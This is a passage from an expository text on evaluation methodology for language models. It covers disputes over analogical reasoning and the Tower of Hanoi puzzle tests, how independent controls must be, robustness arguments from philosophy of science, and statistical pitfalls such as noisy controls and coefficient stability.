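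Lewis and Mitchell's results on another test are harder to explain by counting. *Digit matrices* are grids of numbers with one cell missing, and Webb and colleagues used them in 2023 as further evidence for analogical reasoning. de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reproduced the main effects with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, but they used the same grids, so any artefact in them would have remained. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell. People scored 71.5% on the original grids and 77.1% on the altered ones, while GPT-4 fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either people or GPT-4. When asked where the blank was, GPT-4 answered correctly nine times out of nine, so it had not simply misread the grid. A different auxiliary demand might still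 explain the drop, because a model that has learned to continue text can fill a final blank by continuing the grid but has to go back to fill an earlier one.

Newer models had the same trouble with unfamiliar alphabets. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave simple letter problems to adults, children aged seven to nine, and four models from 2024. All of them then attempted corresponding problems in the Greek alphabet and in a made-up list of keyboard symbols.

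| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o and Llama did better than the children in the Latin alphabet and worse with the symbols. Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models for the letter one or two places before or after a given one. Llama did well at this in Latin and Greek and badly with symbols, the same pattern as on the analogies, so the auxiliary demand of finding neighbouring letters may explain its decline. Claude did about equally well in all three alphabets, so something else must have caused the 22-point fall in its analogy score.

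One possible explanation is the limit of ten tokens per answer, which left the models no room to write out their reasoning. With more room they might have done better, and much stronger models have appeared since. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) also reports mixed results. Advanced models matched people in several conditions but responded differently from people to some changes in the task. On the evidence so far, counting hid part of what GPT-4 could do, but it does not explain every drop in scores under dispute. The 2023 claim was too general for the models that researchers have tested.

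### Long answers and impossible puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which started a similar argument. They tested *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on puzzles that researchers can make gradually harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

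The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size they began to write out less working, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The Apple researchers concluded that the models lacked problem-solving abilities that generalise to harder cases.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author. He later said he had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained mathematical mistakes, but its main objections were serious.

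The first was that the models had to print every move, and some ran into output limits or stopped because the list was getting too long. This can explain only some of the failures. If each move takes about ten tokens, a ten-disk solution needs about 10,000, well within the 64,000 that Apple allowed. The limit would start to prevent complete answers at 13 disks, which need about 82,000. Length also matters because a single wrong move makes the whole answer wrong, so accuracy can collapse on longer puzzles even if the model's ability to choose the next move stays the same. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would solve the five-disk puzzle 97% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the twelve-disk puzzle only 2% of the time.

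Lawsen also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be together without their partner. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, and Apple had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. But unsolvable puzzles cannot explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which can cross in eleven trips. The length of the answer is not a good explanation either, because the model could reliably produce the 31 moves needed for five disks in Tower of Hanoi.

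As an alternative test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported that they did very well. This removes the need for a long answer, but many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model could again succeed from memory. The code in the analogy dispute had much the same drawback.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) ran better follow-up tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and the models still began to fail at around eight disks. When they restricted River Crossing to solvable puzzles, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Output length therefore explained only part of the Tower of Hanoi failures, while the worst River Crossing results came mostly from unsolvable puzzles in the original test.

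### Testing the control

A critic can find many of these problems before publishing. A *positive control* is a case already known to have the property being tested for, which researchers use to show that the test can detect it. A simple search program would have reported that six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three. For the shuffled alphabets, a short program that applies each rule to any given alphabet would confirm the answer key. Such programs show that the questions are sound, but they do not have a language model's difficulties with tokens or long answers. To check for those, researchers could train a small model on the rule in many random alphabets until it reliably solves new ones, then give it the altered test with the same wording and format. If that model also fails, the test is probably at fault.

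Comparing the model with people shows whether the change makes the questions harder in general. Hodel and West tested their students to check the problems, not to set a standard for GPT-3. As they point out, adults outscore children on reasoning tests, and nobody concludes that children cannot reason. The useful comparison is therefore between the model's drop in score and people's drop. Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 on analogies between stories, and rewrote the correct answers so that they no longer matched the original story sentence by sentence. GPT-4 fell from 86% to 72%, while people fell from 78% to 70%. GPT-4 lost only about 5 points more than people did, on a test with just 18 stories, compared with 39 points more on the digit matrices with a moved blank.

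This comparison has limits. People averaged only 26% on Lewis and Mitchell's hardest letter problems, so their scores had little room to fall. And a change that doesn't lower people's scores may still be hard for a model, as the "strawberry" example shows.

So a critic also needs a version of the test that adds the same difficulty but leaves the suspected artefact in place. Suppose a model scores 80% in the ordinary alphabet and 40% in a shuffled one. The critic keeps the ordinary alphabet but sets problems that require just as much counting as the shuffled ones, and the model scores 50%. The extra counting is then enough to explain 30 of the 40 points lost. If the model had scored 78%, it would explain only 2. Hodel and West ran a similar test when they widened the steps to two letters in the ordinary alphabet, and GPT-3 did significantly worse on five of the six types of problem. But their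 test doesn't isolate difficulty, because two-letter steps are probably also rarer in the training text.

The causes are harder to separate when a new test changes several things at once. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, gave reasoning models text versions of a visual IQ test. They then made the patterns longer, widened the range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the pictures contained. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% to 17.0% and DeepSeek R1 from 80.6% to 23.2%. The models clearly could not cope with the combined changes, but these scores alone do not show which change caused the drop.

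The mistakes are often the best guide. A model that relies on a memorised alphabet should sometimes answer as if the ordinary alphabet still applied. Lewis and Mitchell found GPT-3 and GPT-4 doing this, while very few people made such mistakes. A model that miscounts should land a place or two from the right letter. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports where Gemma, a small open model from Google, made errors on problems where "bcd" changes to "acd". After two examples, Gemma got the unchanged last letter right every time, but the first letter, which has to change, only 23.6% of the time. It could evidently copy, so the next step is to check which wrong letters it wrote. Moving the first letter forward instead of back would suggest that it had picked up the wrong rule.

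Some answers that count as mistakes are reasonable. If "abcd" changes to "abce", a person may turn "ijkl" into "ijke" because they think the rule is "replace the last letter with e". Such alternative rules accounted for 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's sample, 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 run code, alternative rules accounted for 38% of its remaining errors, almost the same as for people. This is some of the better evidence that trouble with letter positions had been hiding part of the ability.

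## Checking whether the controls are independent

What remains of a claimed ability after five sound controls can still come from an artefact if all five miss the same one. Suppose five critics test whether model M can pick the valid conclusion out of two. Each removes a different artefact, but they all format their questions with the same script, which leaves the full stop off every invalid conclusion. M could beat chance on all five tests by choosing the conclusion that ends in a full stop, so its five successes are not evidence against that explanation.

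Controls are *independent* when they share no assumption, dataset, prompt or method that could make them miss the same artefact. The critics' controls are not independent, although each one does what it was designed to do.

### Agreement between different methods

Philosophers of science call a result *robust* when several methods lead to it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gives the usual reason for trusting such results. If three methods are each wrong one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only one time in a thousand. But he warns that methods often look independent when they are not, and that good researchers can overlook this for years.

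Wimsatt's example comes from biology. By the late 1970s a dozen mathematical models had addressed *group selection*, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Nearly all of them implied that it would seldom matter in nature. Then the biologist Wade tested group selection on flour beetles in the laboratory and found a strong effect, even when selection on individuals pushed the other way. Wade later found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of these assumptions, and five models contained all of them. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so prejudice does not explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames habits of simplification that the modellers shared.

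A shared weakness reduces the value of the evidence without showing that the claim is false. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes how Avery, MacLeod and McCarty studied a substance that turned harmless bacteria into dangerous ones in 1944. Six kinds of evidence, including its chemical composition, molecular weight and response to enzymes, suggested that the substance was DNA. Critics pointed out that all six relied on the same purification method, and that the chemical tests of the time could have missed up to 5% protein. If that protein had caused the change in the bacteria, all six kinds of evidence would have been misleading. This was a good objection to the evidence, but biologists now accept that the substance was DNA.

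*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives psychologists a way to measure how much a method contributes to its own results. It recommends measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. (A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores have no straight-line relation, and 1 means they have a perfect one.) Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even when the different traits are measured by the same method.

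Their examples mostly fail this test. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test was meant to measure the same traits. The children's ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest. The whole table suggests that the ratings largely reflected how the children rated one another, such as a general liking for some classmates.

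Researchers could build the same table for language models. Suppose they test thirty models on deduction and analogy, using both multiple-choice questions and questions that require a written answer. Scores on multiple-choice deduction correlate at 0.8 with scores on multiple-choice analogy, but at 0.5 with scores on written deduction. A good part of the multiple-choice score must then reflect skill at multiple choice, and a second multiple-choice test of deduction would add less evidence than it seems to. The difference between the two correlations matters more than the size of either, because stronger models tend to do better at everything, which raises all the correlations.

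### Ruling out a live rival

*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) argues that overall difference is the wrong thing to look for, which suggests that controls need not be as different from one another as possible.

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed under his microscope that pollen grains from one plant kept moving about in water. The plant's pollen has an unusual size and shape, so he tried pollen from other plants and saw the same motion. The cause might still have been a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, so Brown tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. In 1905 Einstein explained that the liquid's invisible molecules are in constant motion and jostle the particles.

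Many of these experiments were nearly identical. A fault in the way Brown suspended his particles would have affected both the pollen and the minerals, so the experiments were far from independent in Wimsatt's sense. Each was still useful because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. Schupbach makes this the criterion for a useful new test. The claim should lead us to expect the result, and some rival explanation that has not yet been ruled out should lead us to expect the opposite.

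How much such a test adds depends on how plausible the rival was initially and how well it fitted the earlier results. The fragment of the Sphinx was good evidence because people took vital forces seriously and nothing so far had counted against them, whereas a thirtieth kind of pollen would have added almost nothing. For model M, the most useful sixth control is to put a full stop after every conclusion. This tiny change would be worth much more than a more elaborate control that kept the old script.

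### What three controls are worth

Suppose a real ability would survive each of three controls with probability 0.9. (It would sometimes fail because a control can make the questions harder.) An artefact would survive each with probability 0.2. If the controls are independent, the probability of surviving all three is

real ability: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

artefact: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

The *likelihood ratio* is 0.729/0.008, or about 91, which means this result is about 91 times as probable if the ability is real as if the score comes from an artefact. To update, a person multiplies their earlier odds that the ability is real by this ratio. A sceptic who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should end at about 91%.

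According to Stegenga and Menon, this multiplication requires the results of the controls to be independent of one another both if the ability is real and if it is not. They and Schupbach point out that the second condition is hard to meet because "not real" covers many different artefacts. If an artefact survives one control, that is some reason to think the other controls will miss it too.

Now suppose there is a 15% chance that an artefact, if that is what produced the score, is of a kind that all three controls miss. It then survives all three for certain. The other 85% of the time the controls work independently, as before. The probability that an artefact survives becomes

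0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.008 = 0.1568

and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.729/0.1568, or about 4.6. The same sceptic should now end at 34%.

| Controls survived | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 15% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 91 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 410 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1,845 | 3.9 |

With the blind spot, surviving five controls is only slightly stronger evidence of a real ability than surviving one. An artefact that has passed three controls has a 96% chance of being the kind they all miss, because they would have caught most of the others. A fourth control with the same blind spot would therefore catch almost no more artefacts. It would slightly lower the likelihood ratio, since an artefact in the blind spot always passes and a real ability passes only nine times in ten. If a real ability always passed, the ratio would rise with each control but could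 never exceed 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

A fourth control aimed at the blind spot does much better. Suppose it lets through only 20% of the artefacts that the first three all miss, and does nothing about any others. The ratio becomes

0.6561 / (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.008) ≈ 18

and the sceptic should end at about 66%. This agrees with Schupbach's account, because the fourth control threatens the only rival that was still plausible.

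The 15% chance of a shared blind spot is an assumption. At 30%, the ratio after three controls would be 2.4, and at 1% it would be 41. Even a 1% chance makes the ratio less than half what it would be with no shared blind spot, so people who disagree about that chance can reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same tests.

Using different equipment for each test does not guarantee independence either. Stegenga and Menon invent a murder case in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% and 40% of the others, so each clue alone makes it more likely that the murderer is from La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together make it less likely. This happens because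 of how the traits are combined among the suspects, even though the hair and blood tests have nothing in common. A similar problem arose with the model that could find answers from either memory or length, and only the joint test revealed it.

### What controls on language models tend to share

A shared prompt template is probably the easiest link between controls to overlook, because researchers naturally reuse a script that works. Suppose the script mistakenly leaves the full stops out of its prompts. A second script written from scratch by someone who has not seen the first would be unlikely to repeat the mistake.

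The digit matrices are a real example of a shared item set. Because de Varda and colleagues reused Webb and colleagues' grids, their replication could not have revealed whatever made GPT-4 do much worse when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank.

Models from the same family can also share an artefact. Suppose a company trains small, medium and large versions of a model on the same text, and all three solve a set of puzzles. If the puzzles and their answers were in that text, success by all three is hardly better evidence of reasoning than success by one. Testing models from different companies may not help much, since they were probably trained on many of the same web pages. A model whose training ended before anyone wrote the puzzles would be a better check.

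When answers are too long or varied for a program to mark, researchers often have another model grade them. That grader might give credit to any explanation that repeats the premises in order, even if the reasoning is unsound. A model that always repeats the premises would then keep its high score when critics changed the questions, wording and vocabulary. A second grader may not help if the researchers adjusted it until it agreed with the first. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, makes the same point about laboratory techniques, which scientists often calibrate against older ones. Researchers could instead have people grade a sample of the answers without seeing the grader's scores, or switch to questions that a program can mark.

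The last thing controls may share is the way their interventions are built. Some experiments alter a model's internal activity and check whether the model can report the change, as several groups have done with "injected thoughts". Suppose, in another invented example, that every team makes its alteration for "ocean" by recording the model's activity on that word and subtracting its average activity on other words. The alteration might only make the model more likely to say "ocean", so the model could name the right concept without detecting anything. Rewording the question or testing a hundred other concepts would not expose the problem if the teams built every alteration the same way. One remedy would be to build some alterations from passages that describe the sea without naming it. Another would be to ask whether anything has changed, without asking what, and to include trials with no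 alteration.

A feature that several controls share is a problem only if it has a real chance of being faulty. Stegenga and Menon point out that two instruments can both rely on the theory of light waves without harm, because the theory is so well established. Likewise, five critics can use the same program to count the right answers, provided that somebody has checked it.

Critics can also look for a shared blind spot directly, by planting artefacts. They might train 20 small models, each to rely on a different known cue, and run all three controls on every model. If each control misses about four of the 20 and the misses are independent, probably no model will get past all three. If three models do, the controls share a blind spot, and the cues those models use suggest what the next control should target. However, critics can plant only the artefacts they have thought of.

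### Conflicting results

Stegenga argues that methods conflict in most of science, so scientists can seldom rely on agreement between them. When he was writing, doctors tended to believe that influenza spreads by contact and large droplets, since outbreaks rarely jumped long distances and hospital staff seldom caught it without close contact. Some virologists thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models, animal experiments with mixed results and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. Health departments had to decide which masks to buy, but had no agreed method for weighing the different kinds of evidence. Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases, because having several kinds of evidence created the problem.

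Tests of language models conflict in the same way. For instance, the gap between Janeiro and colleagues' English and Spanish models depended on the scoring rule, and averaging the results would not meaningfully measure how much more knowledge the English model contained.

Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, replies to Stegenga that robustness is still an important aim of research. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024), in *Persistent evidential discordance*, accept that conflicting findings give scientists a reason to disagree, but add that they can lead to discoveries. In the dispute over letter-string analogies, for example, conflicting results led both sides to measure what GPT-4 could do with letter positions. Stegenga is right that counting the methods on each side does not resolve a conflict. It is more useful to find out which difference between the methods produces the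 conflict, and that usually takes another experiment.

### One good method or several

Robert Hudson doubts that agreement between methods adds much, even when none of them conflict. In *Seeing Things* (2014) he argues that scientists should rely on the most reliable method they have and can safely ignore the rest. He also complains that nobody has made clear what it means for two methods to be independent.

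Both sides of this argument cite the *mesosome*, a bag-shaped structure that biologists saw in bacteria under the electron microscope. For about 15 years, they found mesosomes in samples prepared in a variety of ways, before concluding that the preparation was creating them. That looks like a failure of robustness. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, replies that mesosomes were never robust, because whether they appeared depended on how biologists prepared the sample. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects this defence, arguing that biologists changed their minds because they came to trust one method more than the others, and that agreement between methods had little to do with it.

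Stegenga's review of *Seeing Things* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* defends robustness as useful but fallible. Suppose one small randomised trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2%, while ten large studies of a less reliable kind find that it raises the risk by 1%. A doctor who ignored the ten studies would be discarding evidence, because less reliable studies still have some value.

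The review also defends an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober about witnesses. Suppose a witness reports a robbery with probability 0.8 if it happened and 0.2 if it did not. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 4. An equally reliable second witness who has not spoken to the first raises the ratio to 16. Hudson objects that by Sober's reasoning the first witness could raise it to 16 by repeating the report. But after the first report we already know what the witness says, so the repetition leaves the ratio at 4. Running the same control twice on the same questions is much like asking one witness again, except that it may correct for random variation in the model's answers.

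Hudson's advice still partly holds when the extra methods are poor. A second witness who is right only 55% of the time would raise the ratio from 4 to just 4.9, and questioning the first one more carefully might be a better use of the effort. A single well-understood control can also achieve a lot. Niven and Kao's mirrored items made a separate control for each telltale word unnecessary, but even a thousand more of them would have missed cues that combined words from the claim and the warrant.

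## Judging whether the residue has stopped shrinking

The scores 90, 75, 66 and 63 look as if they are about to level off at around 60. Scores can fall by smaller and smaller steps like this even when the effect comes entirely from one artefact, if each control removes only part of it. The pattern therefore doesn't establish what a proponent will naturally conclude, that the critics have found the large artefacts, the later controls had little left to remove, and the rest is the ability.

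### Noisy controls

Suppose researchers give 100 language models two multiple-choice tests of deductive reasoning. Scores on the two tests correlate at 0.5, but only because some models are better than others at guessing the right option from its wording. The researchers mistakenly conclude that both tests measure an ability to reason.

A critic suspects this and measures each model's guessing skill with a short quiz that shows the options without the premises. A short quiz is a noisy measure, and its scores correlate at only 0.5 with each reasoning test. The critic then calculates the *partial correlation* between the two tests, which is roughly their correlation among models with the same quiz score. When the control correlates equally with both tests, the formula is

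partial correlation = (r − a²) / (1 − a²)

where r is the correlation between the two tests and a is the correlation of the control with each of them. With one quiz, this gives (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.33.

To do better, the critic writes more quizzes, with errors that are independent of one another, and controls for the average score. Guessing skill accounts for half the variance of each test and each quiz, which is why any two of them correlate at 0.5. If each has a variance of 1, averaging k quizzes keeps the half that comes from guessing skill and cuts the half that comes from noise to 1/(2k). The variance of the average is therefore 1/2 + 1/(2k), or (k + 1)/(2k), while its covariance with each test is still 1/2. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variances gives

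a² = (1/4) / ((k + 1)/(2k)) = k / (2(k + 1))

Putting this into the first formula, with r = 1/2, and multiplying top and bottom by 2(k + 1) leaves

partial correlation = 1 / (k + 2)

So the correlation starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.17, and all of it comes from guessing skill. With 100 models, the 95% interval around 0.20 runs from about 0 to 0.38, so the last drop of 0.03 is easy to miss. The researchers would probably report that the residue had settled at a little under 0.2. It is still falling toward zero, but slowly, because each new quiz measures the same skill again and only slightly reduces the noise in the average. The critic would need 18 quizzes to bring the correlation down to 0.05.

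A residue that contains some real ability can look much the same. Suppose guessing skill contributes 0.4 to the original correlation and a shared ability contributes 0.1. The quizzes are slightly less noisy than before, so each quiz still has a correlation of 0.5 with each test.

| Quizzes averaged | Artefact only | Artefact and ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
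| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.17 |

After one quiz the two cases are identical, and after four they are still close. The correlation between quizzes distinguishes them better. If two quizzes have independent errors, their correlation equals their *reliability*, the share of the variation in a measure that reflects what it is supposed to measure. It is 0.5 in the first case and 0.625 in the second. Dividing a² by the reliability gives the value that a perfect quiz would have. With the artefact alone, that is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and the partial correlation is zero. With some ability, it is 0.25/0.625 = 0.4, and the partial correlation is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. Given plenty of models, two quizzes are therefore enough to estimate where each series will end. If the quizzes share a flaw, however, their correlation will overstate their reliability, and the correction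 will be too small.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream. On hot days, people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools. In simulated data for 120 days, sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02. But when they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the correlation was still 0.33 and highly significant. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, a spurious correlation remained after controlling for heat ratings 92% of the time.

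More data makes this mistake more likely. When there is no effect, a test at the usual 5% level should find one only one time in twenty. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually accept, the rate is 16% for a study of 3,000 people and moderate correlations. For 30,000 people it is 25%, even though they assumed weaker correlations. With a reliability of 0.4, the two rates are 48% and 76%. A large sample shows more clearly that something is left after the control, but that may be the part of the artefact the control failed to measure. Researchers can put tens of thousands of questions to a language model cheaply, so they should expect statistically significant residues of this kind.

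Many controls on language models are noisy in the same way. To rule out memory, a critic might delete every test question that appears word for word in a sample of the training text. A second filter might delete questions that share eight words in a row with that text, and a third might delete those that share five. Each filter catches some remembered questions that the previous one missed, but they all look for shared wording, so none catches a question that appeared in the training text only in translation. Once only such questions are left, the residue stops shrinking even though it is still due to memory.

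The size of a partial correlation also cannot show whether the critic controlled for an artefact or for part of the ability. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (2025) gives the example of testing whether energy intake is associated with blood pressure after controlling for sodium. Sodium might be a separate influence on blood pressure that is correlated with eating more, or it might be how eating more raises blood pressure. The statistical test is the same in both cases, and the correlations can be too. In *Binding-Motivated Contextuality*, Shavit (2026) plans to correlate people's performance on a perceptual task and a judgement task after removing what a control for general consistency explains in each. The plan includes a proof that a remaining correlation could not identify a common cause, however many people took part.

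### Coefficient stability

Economists often have to estimate an effect without an experiment. They add the controls they have, and if the estimate hardly changes, they take this as a sign that the factors they could not measure don't matter much either. Oster (2019) warns in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability* that they also need to know how much of the outcome the controls explain before drawing this conclusion.

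For example, an economist might worry that education appears to raise wages only because able people get more of it. Suppose ability has two parts that are related to education in the same way, but one varies a lot between people and the other varies little. Controlling for the part that varies little barely changes the estimated effect of education, because that part explains little of the variation in wages. The estimate looks solid even if education has no effect.

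Oster gives an approximate formula for the effect that would remain if the economist could also control for the unmeasured factors. Writing 0 for the analysis without controls and 1 for the analysis with them, it is

β* ≈ β₁ − δ (β₀ − β₁) (Rmax − R₁) / (R₁ − R₀)

- β* is the corrected effect.
- β₀ and β₁ are the estimated effects without and with the controls.
- R₀ and R₁ are the shares of the variation in the outcome that the two analyses explain (usually written R²).
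- Rmax is the share that an analysis would explain if it included the unmeasured factors as well.
- δ compares how strongly the unmeasured and measured factors are related to the supposed cause. A value of 1, or *equal selection*, means that they are equally related to it.

For a language model, the supposed cause could be whether a conclusion is valid, and the outcome could be the model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the conclusion follows. Suppose the model rates valid conclusions 0.40 points higher than invalid ones, and validity explains 0.10 of the variation in its ratings. After controlling for length and everyday plausibility, the difference falls to 0.25 points, and the three variables together explain 0.40 of the variation.

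The controls have explained another 0.30 of the variation and removed 0.15 points of the effect, or half a point per unit of variation. If δ is 1 and Rmax is 0.60, the unmeasured cues can explain another 0.20, so they should remove another 0.10 points:

β* ≈ 0.25 − 1 × 0.15 × (0.60 − 0.40)/(0.40 − 0.10) = 0.15

If Rmax is 0.90, they can explain another 0.50 and should remove 0.25 points, which leaves nothing.

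Now suppose that the controls had cut the effect only from 0.40 to 0.38 while raising the explained share from 0.10 to 0.12. Many people would find this more reassuring, but the effect looks stable only because these controls explain little of the variation in the ratings. It fell by as much as the explained share rose. If it kept falling at that rate until the explained share reached an Rmax of 0.60, it would drop by another 0.48, giving a corrected effect of 0.38 − 0.48 = −0.10.

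The choice of Rmax matters a great deal. Joseph Altonji, Todd Elder and Christopher Taber, who proposed an earlier version of the method in 2005, set it at 1 and asked how large δ would have to be to eliminate the effect. They regarded a result as robust if that δ was above 1. In the first example, where the effect fell to 0.25, δ is 0.25/(0.15 × 2), or about 0.83, so the result fails their test. Oster thinks an Rmax of 1 is often too strict, because some variation is measurement error or luck, and suggests 1.3 times R₁. That would be 0.52 here, and the corrected effect would be 0.19. The figure of 1.3 comes from randomised experiments in leading economics journals, at least 90% of whose results survive at that value.

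In a 2016 draft of the article, Oster looked at 76 results from 27 well-cited papers that appealed to stable estimates. Only two papers mentioned how much the controls explained. About 45% of the results would survive with Rmax set to 1.3 times R₁. The method did fairly well on education and wage data constructed so that the true effect was known. The range between the ordinary and corrected estimates contained the true effect 89% of the time, compared with 62% for the ordinary confidence interval.

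Even so, the formula is better as a warning than as an estimate. Oster recommends a more complicated version for actual use because the simple one needs restrictive assumptions. Oster also points out that an estimate can stay exactly the same as controls are added while the bias is large. Basu (2021), in *Bias-Adjusted Treatment Effects Under Equal Selection*, objects that even with equal selection, the method gives a single answer only under further assumptions, which theory cannot justify. Basu also argues that the method does not work when the estimate falls as researchers add controls, as it does in the example and in most disputes about language models.

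The practice that carries over best to language models is reporting how much a control explains. For a control that rewrites the questions, this means running a program that is given only the suspected cue from each question, on both the old and new versions. If the program scores 70% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones, the control removed a usable cue, and a model whose score stays the same was probably not relying on it. If the program scored only 51% on the old questions, the control had almost no usable cue to remove.

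Rmax is also easier to estimate for a model than for wages. Researchers can give the model the same argument many times, in different wordings, and see how much the ratings vary. If 30% of the variation comes from the wording and randomness in the model's output, properties of the arguments can explain at most 70%. Rmax is then 0.70, and the corrected effect in the example is 0.10. This correction would be too lenient, however, if the wording contained one of the suspected cues.

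Equal selection is much harder to defend. Critics usually test the cues they think matter most, so the remaining ones may matter less. But critics tend to think of cues that people notice, and a model may rely on patterns no person would spot. We can't tell from the measured cues which consideration is stronger. The formula also adds the contributions of different cues, which would fail badly for a model that can find the answer from either memory or length.

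Researchers who test a model seldom need such assumptions. An economist cannot assign university degrees at random, but these researchers can write questions in which the valid and invalid conclusions are equally long and equally plausible. Length and plausibility then no longer indicate which conclusions are valid, however strongly the model responds to them. The formula is more useful for old results from a model that its developer has withdrawn, since nobody can give that model new questions.

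### The argument over unexplained remainders

A residue that survives good controls is still only an unexplained result, and people disagree about how much it shows. In 1830 the astronomer John Herschel advised scientists to subtract the effects of all known causes from a complicated phenomenon and investigate what was left. John Stuart Mill made this one of the rules in *A System of Logic* (1843) and called it the *method of residues*. By this rule, if known causes account for part of a phenomenon, the remaining causes must account for the rest.

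The method soon had a famous success. Uranus was straying from the path predicted from the gravity of the Sun and the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the difference, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. The method worked less well for one of Herschel's own examples, Encke's comet, which kept returning slightly earlier than gravity alone could explain. Herschel took this as a sign that a thin medium in space was resisting the comet's motion, but astronomers now attribute it to jets of gas from the comet itself. The residue was real, but Herschel's list of possible causes was incomplete. Mill warned of this danger and said that the method was conclusive only if one could test the remaining cause separately or deduce its effect from known laws.

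The physiologist Hudson Hoagland took a much harder line in *Science* in 1969, writing about reports of unidentified flying objects. Most such objects turn out to be planets, balloons, aircraft and the like. Hoagland argued that some cases will always lack an explanation because the data are poor or the witnesses were mistaken or lying. He wrote that "unexplained cases are simply unexplained" and can never be evidence for any hypothesis.

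Arithmetic supports part of this argument. If every report is an ordinary misperception and investigators can identify 95% of them, every 10,000 reports will leave about 500 unexplained. The number of unexplained cases can therefore grow for decades without making alien visitors any more likely.

The astronomer J. Allen Hynek, who had advised the US Air Force on UFO reports since 1948, wanted scientists to study only the cases that trained investigators could not explain. In *Twenty Years of UFO Reports*, Hynek (1969) considers the objection that these cases might just be the extreme end of ordinary human error. He replies that the objection assumes all the reports are of the same kind. If somebody measured the fruit in an apple orchard and included some watermelons, the largest fruit would not be unusual apples. That is true, but we can tell a watermelon from an apple without relying on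 size. Hynek needed a comparable sign, other than the failure to explain them, that the unexplained reports were different.

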